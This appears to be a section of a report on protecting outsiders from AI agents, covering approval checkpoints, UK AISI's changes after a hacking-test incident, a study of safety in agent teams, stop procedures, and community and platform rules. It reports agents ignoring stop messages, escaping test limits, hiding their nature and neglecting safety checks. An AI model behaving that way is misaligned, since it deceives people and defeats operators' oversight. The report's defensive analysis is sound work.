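A source is still useful if the agent or a person can open it. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that saves the original conversation before extracting any facts, so a later reader can go back to it. An agent that checked the original conversation behind Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof" would have found a polite refusal. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that goes further by answering only from items it can cite, each stored with a level of confidence. Both approaches take more storage and more reading than a one-line note, and neither helps if the original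 source was wrong.

### Approval before anything leaves

The most direct way to protect outsiders is to have a person approve each email, post or merge. Reid and colleagues place such checkpoints in the harness, outside the model. For example, the agent could write drafts while a separate program holds the password for the email or GitHub account and sends a draft only after the operator approves its exact text. The approval requirement would then hold even if a line were deleted from SOUL.md or lost in a summary.

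Tekofsky reports that the AI Village organisers instructed agents not to send unsolicited email, which is a weaker safeguard. Such an instruction is easy to give and may work well, but it depends on every agent remembering it and agreeing on what counts as unsolicited. In the replays of the Mythos 5 attack, an explicit order not to attack usually stopped the agent, but not every time.

Approving each of the village's 300 emails at two minutes apiece would have taken someone ten hours over two weeks, and a person who has approved fifty good drafts may stop reading them properly. Approving facts instead would take less time. The operator could check once whether Heifer had endorsed the tool, with the original email attached, and the harness could hold back any draft that made a factual claim not on the approved list. Approvers also need to see the source behind a claim, because a fluent email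 about a charity's "validation" can look fine to someone who hasn't read the charity's reply.

For hacking tests, UK AISI has announced three main changes since its July incident.

| Before | Change |
|---|---|
| Internet access was standard for this kind of test | Staff must justify it each time, and finer controls will limit what agents can reach |
| General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic afterwards | Monitoring built for the test will watch each run and can flag or block actions as they happen |
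| Some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution | Extra checks will confirm that a task is correctly specified and solvable in the intended way |

The institute already used fine network controls in its other evaluations, but it hadn't revisited the exception for hacking tests quickly enough as models improved. It hasn't published results for the changes, so the argument for them is based on what went wrong. The first two would make it harder for an agent to reach a stranger. The third addresses the reason it might try, and any operator can easily copy it by making sure that an agent has an honest way to finish or to report that it can't. The main drawback of the first two is that they make tests less realistic, since an agent cut off from the internet can't show everything it can do there.

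### Putting someone in charge of safety

When several agents share a job, each may leave the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. In the standard team, a manager split the work into eight parts for eight coders, and all nine agents ran the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

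In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating *n* patients therefore costs an average of

500 + 35*n* dollars

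At $1,000, the program can treat 14 patients and catch at most half the sepsis cases. Catching 95% requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between the two, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

Teams chose worse than single agents, and the difference was largest for the most capable model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then tried changing the team.

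| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the standard team, all models | Share of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 84% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made that coder responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either, and neither did telling them all to report concerns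 to the manager.

Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Some said that fixing it was another agent's job. The safety lead changed these habits. The document hardly affected them, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. This may be why the safety lead and the document worked best together.

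A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a similar ranking but different gaps between teams and single agents. Mythos Preview lost 3 points when it worked as a team, and the other models lost 12 to 17. With both the lead and the document, most teams scored close to the single agent, but Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind. Neglected checks also explained less of the gap on this task. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's record on a different task.

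The study covers only Claude models, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic. It also measured choices between safety and other goals rather than false statements, so applying it to false claims is partly guesswork. Still, the Heifer story is consistent with the study's findings, because every agent could have reread the original email but none was assigned to do it. An operator could make one agent responsible for the truth of everything the team sends out, and give it access to the sources and the power to hold messages back.

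### A stop that works

A stop procedure has to work even if the model doesn't follow it, never receives it or loses it from its context. The failures in the earlier cases suggest what the procedure should include.

1. End the program that runs the agent, and cancel its passwords and access keys. A chat message saying "stop" can be a polite first step, but Summer Yue's agent went on deleting email after she sent several.
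2. Cancel everything that could start it again, including scheduled checks, helper agents and queued messages.
3. Save the log and the agent's files before cleaning up. Without them nobody can tell an order the agent ignored from one that never arrived.
4. Find out what the agent left in other people's projects and inboxes, undo what can be undone, and tell the people affected.
5. Let only a named person restart it, after changing whatever went wrong.

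UK AISI did most of this in July. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and ended the runs within the hour. They also isolated the machines, cut off internal access to the most capable models, and later worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had dealt with. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert, so detecting it sooner would have saved far more time than stopping the agents faster.

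The operator needs to be reachable, because an outsider is often the first to notice a problem. The agent's profile should list a contact address that a person checks, and that person should be able to shut the agent down without first finding a colleague. A second person should have the same access to cover nights and holidays. The operator also needs to know whom to call at the email provider or code host in case someone steals the agent's account and locks the operator out.

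Operators could let outsiders pause an agent. The harness could check replies to the agent for a fixed phrase and, when the phrase appears, suspend all the agent's activity in that project and alert the operator. The pause would not depend on the model's output, so it would work even if the model would have rejected the request as unreasonable. Pranksters would sometimes use the phrase, but an unnecessary pause usually means losing a few hours of the agent's work. Only the operator could restart the agent, so an impostor could not use the phrase to take control.

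Operators should also practise stopping the agent. They can give it a long, harmless job, ask the backup person to stop it from a phone, and check the next morning that it hasn't started again.

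## What can communities and platforms do?

A careful operator can prevent many false claims, but a project can't choose who runs the agents that turn up. MJ Rathbun's operator discouraged the agent from asking questions, and nobody has established who ran the agent at Fedora. Communities therefore need measures that still work when the operator is careless or can't be found. They can set rules and reject contributions that break them. Platforms can limit what accounts do and keep records of their activity.

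### Rules about who answers for a contribution

As of mid-2026, Matplotlib's guide lists "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" as an unacceptable use. This covers comments and bug reports as well as pull requests. People may use AI to understand the existing code, look for ideas or proofread, but they may not submit output they don't fully understand or take on a problem they couldn't have solved without AI. The project may ban people who harm it through irresponsible use.

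The guide also explains the purpose of "good first issues", which MJ Rathbun missed, and warns that the project closes AI-generated pull requests for them. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a scientific software project, similarly bars AI from easy issues because "The value of solving those is for a human to learn by doing".

NumPy, the numerical library that matplotlib builds on, also bans autonomous pull requests in its *AI Policy*. It tells contributors not to let AI write their explanations either: "If the developers want to chat with a chatbot, they can do so themselves." That rule would have helped at Anaconda, where an agent kept answering objections until the maintainers merged a useless patch. A maintainer could have ended the discussion because the replies were AI-generated, without first proving that the patch was wrong.

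Fedora is more permissive. Under Brooks's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (2025), people may use AI, but "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable". They must disclose their use of AI when a significant part of the contribution comes unchanged from a tool, usually by adding a line that begins "Assisted-by:" to the note saved with the change. Whoever accepts a contribution is also accountable for that decision. LWN's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* reports that some contributors found the draft too friendly to AI and others found it too restrictive.

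It's FOSS argues that this policy "had no way to apply" to the agent in Fedora's bug tracker, because the agent was working through a stolen account. The theft is unproven, and Fedora could clean up without establishing whether it happened. But the policy couldn't prevent the damage, because it relies on contributors to check their own work and disclose how they produced it.

In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview sponsored by Red Hat, the company's Brian Proffitt says some projects' pull-request forms ask whether AI wrote the patch and, if so, what the prompts were. He calls these forms "human speed bumps" and admits that they depend partly on honesty. Having to explain a patch may make a hurried person notice that they don't understand it, but an agent can produce a fluent explanation in seconds.

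Security reports usually go through a private channel, which keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed but doesn't stop false reports. To reduce those, a project can screen reporters, for example by accepting only a few trial reports from anyone without a good record, or require a small program that triggers the flaw. Requiring a program works better when the reporter is an undisclosed agent, because reviewers can run the program without knowing who wrote it. Someone still has to check what the program does, since it could demonstrate something harmless.

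| Rule | Failure it addresses | How an undisclosed agent would fare |
|---|---|---|
| A human must understand the change, and agents may not take part (matplotlib) | Patches that nobody can vouch for, and agents taking jobs meant for newcomers | Gets through if its patch and replies look human |
| A human is accountable and discloses AI use (Fedora) | Errors that nobody answers for | Gets through until somebody notices, and the account may then lead to the wrong person |
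| No generated article text (English Wikipedia) | Invented facts and sources | Its text stays up until an editor recognises it |
| Approval before a bot edits (English Wikipedia) | Automated editing that nobody has checked | Edits through an ordinary account |
| Questions about AI on the pull-request form | Hidden AI use, and contributors who don't understand their patches | Answers "no", or invents an explanation |
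| A private security channel that requires a demonstration | Early disclosure and imaginary flaws | Faces the same test as everyone else |

### Wikipedia's ban on generated text

English Wikipedia adopted the broadest of these rules on 20 March 2026. *Writing articles with large language models*, the guideline, prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate rules. A slightly later version, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), narrows "refinements" to "basic copyedits".

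Adair explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) that the previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. An agent that rewrote half of an existing article would not have broken that guideline, although it would still have needed approval as a bot. Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist under that older approval rule, about two weeks before the ban.

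Reports of the vote give two counts, 40 to 2 and 44 to 2. The first is the better figure to cite because its origin is clearer. It comes from 404 Media, which interviewed the editor who proposed the rule, Ilyas Lebleu (Chaotic Enby on Wikipedia), for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age repeats the figure and credits 404 Media. Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits both counts. Wikipedia's own newspaper gives no count in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). Support was about 95% either way, and Wikipedia weighs the arguments in such discussions as well as the number of votes.

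The German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February by a much narrower margin, with almost two thirds in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

An editor who suspects a breach has to show evidence of it. The English guideline says that some people write like language models and that "More evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions". This requirement protects honest editors, but it also makes the ban hard to enforce against a competent agent.

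*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes another Wikipedia rule, for deleting new pages without discussion if they contain remarks meant for a chatbot's user, references to things that don't exist, or nonsensical citations. This rule avoids the problem because the evidence is on the page, so nobody has to admit to using a chatbot. However, it only catches pages with obvious faults, which a competent agent can avoid.

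### Why disclosure costs honest agents most

The day before Wikipedia adopted the ban, editors reported HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent that ignored warnings and hid its location. According to The Wikipedian, it was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It never said it was an agent, and editors still only suspect that it was.

Wikipedia blocked both accounts, but TomWikiAssist faced much more scrutiny because it disclosed more. When challenged, it admitted to being an agent and named its model and operator. Editors could then use a string designed to stop that model, question the agent and look through its operator's code, and journalists could contact the operator. Nobody has publicly identified HermeneuticMind's operator or model. Lebleu told ForkLog that editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it operated openly, while others have an interest in hiding.

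A project that bans agents outright gives their operators a reason to hide. Suppose maintainers detect one hidden agent's patch in five and merge half of the rest. Each hidden patch then has a 40% chance of acceptance, whereas an openly submitted one has none. If detection costs the operator an account worth *L* accepted patches, hiding pays on average

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × *L* = 0.4 − 0.2*L*

which is above zero whenever *L* is less than 2. A new account takes minutes to create, so *L* is usually close to zero. The penalty matters only to someone with a reputation to lose, such as a long-standing contributor.

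Projects can reduce this incentive by treating disclosed agents better than hidden ones. Wikipedia already does this in principle, since an approved bot may edit. A software project could put disclosed agents in a slower queue, with a limit on open pull requests, and permanently ban accounts that lie. The project would then have to review some work that it could ignore under a complete ban.

Projects also need a quick way to handle suspected violations. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches coding and data skills, bans contributions by agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*. The policy gives maintainers a standard reply to post when a contribution seems to break the rules, asking for changes, clarification or human review. Pasting the reply takes seconds, which removes some of the agent's advantage in a long argument, and it gives a wrongly suspected person a chance to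 answer.

Some editors think Wikipedia needs no special rule for agents because it already restricts "bot-like editing". Others point out that this rule mainly targets speed and volume, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. The Wikipedian counted more than 140 comments from more than 36 people in that debate.

### Limits, labels and records

In February 2026 GitHub gave maintainers two new repository settings. One turns off pull requests altogether, and the other accepts them only from collaborators, the people a project has already given permission to change its code. Both settings stop an agent without that permission, even if it hides that it is an AI, but they also shut out every human newcomer. The developer Hayden Bleasel writes in *The value of open source* (2026) that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests entirely.

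GitHub had an older and milder tool, which temporarily stops accounts less than a day old from taking part in a project. This might have kept out Mythos 5's invented supporters, but it would have done little about Kai Gritun, whose 103 pull requests were spread over two weeks and 95 repositories. Only GitHub could see that pattern, because it spanned so many projects. If GitHub had limited new accounts to one pull request a day across the site, Kai Gritun could have opened only about 14 in that time. Few human newcomers would notice this limit, although an operator could get around it by creating more accounts.

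Since December 2025, an automatic filter on English Wikipedia has checked new edits for signs of AI-generated text. In September 2026, the site added a filter for citations that seem to come from a chatbot, and the editing page began to warn people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden markers. That warning will mostly reach careless people, and it will miss agents that send their edits directly to Wikipedia's software.

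Labels have the same weakness as other kinds of disclosure. GitHub marks registered apps as bots, but an agent that logs in through an ordinary account looks like any other user. The site could add a label itself when an account's behaviour reveals that an agent is running it, as MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity did. Any mistakes would label real people as bots, so the owner of a suspected account should have a way to object.

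A platform can also preserve evidence that outsiders can't, such as the history of the vanished GitHub account behind the Anaconda patch. It can hide harmful material from the public and keep a private copy, along with the login records, for a fixed period. In the Fedora case, those records might show whether someone had stolen the account. They wouldn't show what instructions the agent had, since its transcript is on the operator's computer, but the operator might save the transcript if the platform asked quickly. Keeping login records for longer also reduces everyone else's privacy.

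### Linking an agent to its operator

GitHub's terms of service already allow automated accounts only if a human sets them up, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what they do. Maintainers who deal with these accounts may not see any of this information. Shambaugh argued on The Shamblog for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for requiring platforms to enforce those rules.

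Publishing every operator's name would be the simplest way to link an agent to a person, but it conflicts with the right to contribute under a pseudonym, which many communities protect. Wikipedia forbids editors to reveal each other's identities. When TomWikiAssist named its operator, editors had to ask whether anyone was responsible for the disclosure and whether the name was real, since an agent can invent an operator as easily as a customer.

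A platform could instead check the operator's identity privately, tell maintainers only that it has done so, and give them a button for contacting the operator. It would reveal the name only under a court order. Maintainers could then report a problem without knowing who the operator was or relying on the agent's word. This still wouldn't settle a case like Fedora's, because the verified name might belong to the victim of a theft. It's FOSS reports that Fedora's developers resumed arguing about compulsory two-factor login, but much of the agent's activity took place in Bugzilla, which has a separate account system that may not support it.

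Once an agent's operator is known, the claim that the agent acted alone may be a poor defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still raise other defences, such as that the harm wasn't foreseeable. Neither the ruling nor the law would have helped Shambaugh much while the operator remained anonymous.

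Jason Brooks, who wrote Fedora's policy, argues in the RedMonk interview that behind every agent is a person who started it, and that "Somebody is always paying the token bill" (the charge for running the model). MJ Rathbun's operator could have taken away the agent's accounts or switched it off. The agent disagreed that its operator was responsible, and wrongly argued in a comment quoted on The Shamblog that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

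### Should the author matter?

People who want contributions judged on merit have good examples. OpenSSL is safer because an agent found three of its flaws, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites Google's figure that its agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in about half a year. Rejecting a useful fix because an agent wrote it can leave users exposed to the flaw. A ban on AI contributions may also lead maintainers to accuse people of using AI when they merely write like a chatbot.

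The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for packaging web applications, accepts part of this argument. It lets contributors use any tool, as long as they read and review everything before asking others to. In February 2026, when the operating-system project NuttX considered copying matplotlib's policy, one contributor proposed softer wording that would target low-value contributions by agents and still allow good ones.

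Nobody knows whether a patch is good until someone has reviewed it. Brooks points out that writing code now takes almost no effort, while getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. CodeMender is consistent with this, because Google's researchers checked its patches before submitting them. MJ Rathbun's operator left that first review to strangers.

On issues reserved for newcomers, the quality of a patch matters less than whether its author might become a regular contributor. Suppose a maintainer could fix an easy fault in half an hour but needs an hour to review somebody else's fix. The project loses half an hour on each one. But if one newcomer in twenty stays and later contributes 100 hours of work, each first patch leads to an average of five hours of later work. An agent could also submit more patches, but somebody would have to review each of them, and the agent would have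 used up a task that might have trained a future maintainer.

Wikipedia's editors have another reason to object to AI-generated articles, which better models wouldn't remove. One editor, Barkeep49, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write the encyclopedia. But they object more to generated articles than to AI itself. One editor had GPT-5 look for errors in each day's featured article, and it suggested 56 in a month for people to check.

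Whether to accept AI contributions therefore depends partly on the task. A security flaw with a working demonstration is quick to check and dangerous to ignore, so there is a strong case for accepting a report of one from anyone, including an AI agent. The case for accepting an agent's fix is weak when a project has set aside an easy issue for beginners. For ordinary patches, the answer depends on how much checking the contributor has done and whether reviewers can trust it. Shambaugh told MJ Rathbun that matplotlib's policy would change as AI became more reliable. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, debated the question in early 2026 without reaching a decision, as Brockmeier reported in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (2026). By August its members had eight proposals to vote on, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

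### Little evidence on what works

Matplotlib, Fedora and Wikipedia give reasons for their rules but no figures on what the rules have achieved. Proffitt believes the questions on Red Hat's forms are helping but calls the evidence anecdotal. Zorz, summarising a paper by six computing experts, notes that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself. The best-known intervention, curl's decision to stop paying for security reports, coincided with better models, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

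The share of contributors who disclose AI use is the easiest number to collect, but it could mislead. If it falls from 30% to 15% after a project bans agents, half of those contributors may have stopped using AI or may just have stopped admitting it. A better study would compare similar projects that adopted a rule at different times, measuring how many hours reviewers spend per accepted change and how many newcomers return with a second change. GitHub could run a version of this study by offering a new limit to some projects a few months before others.
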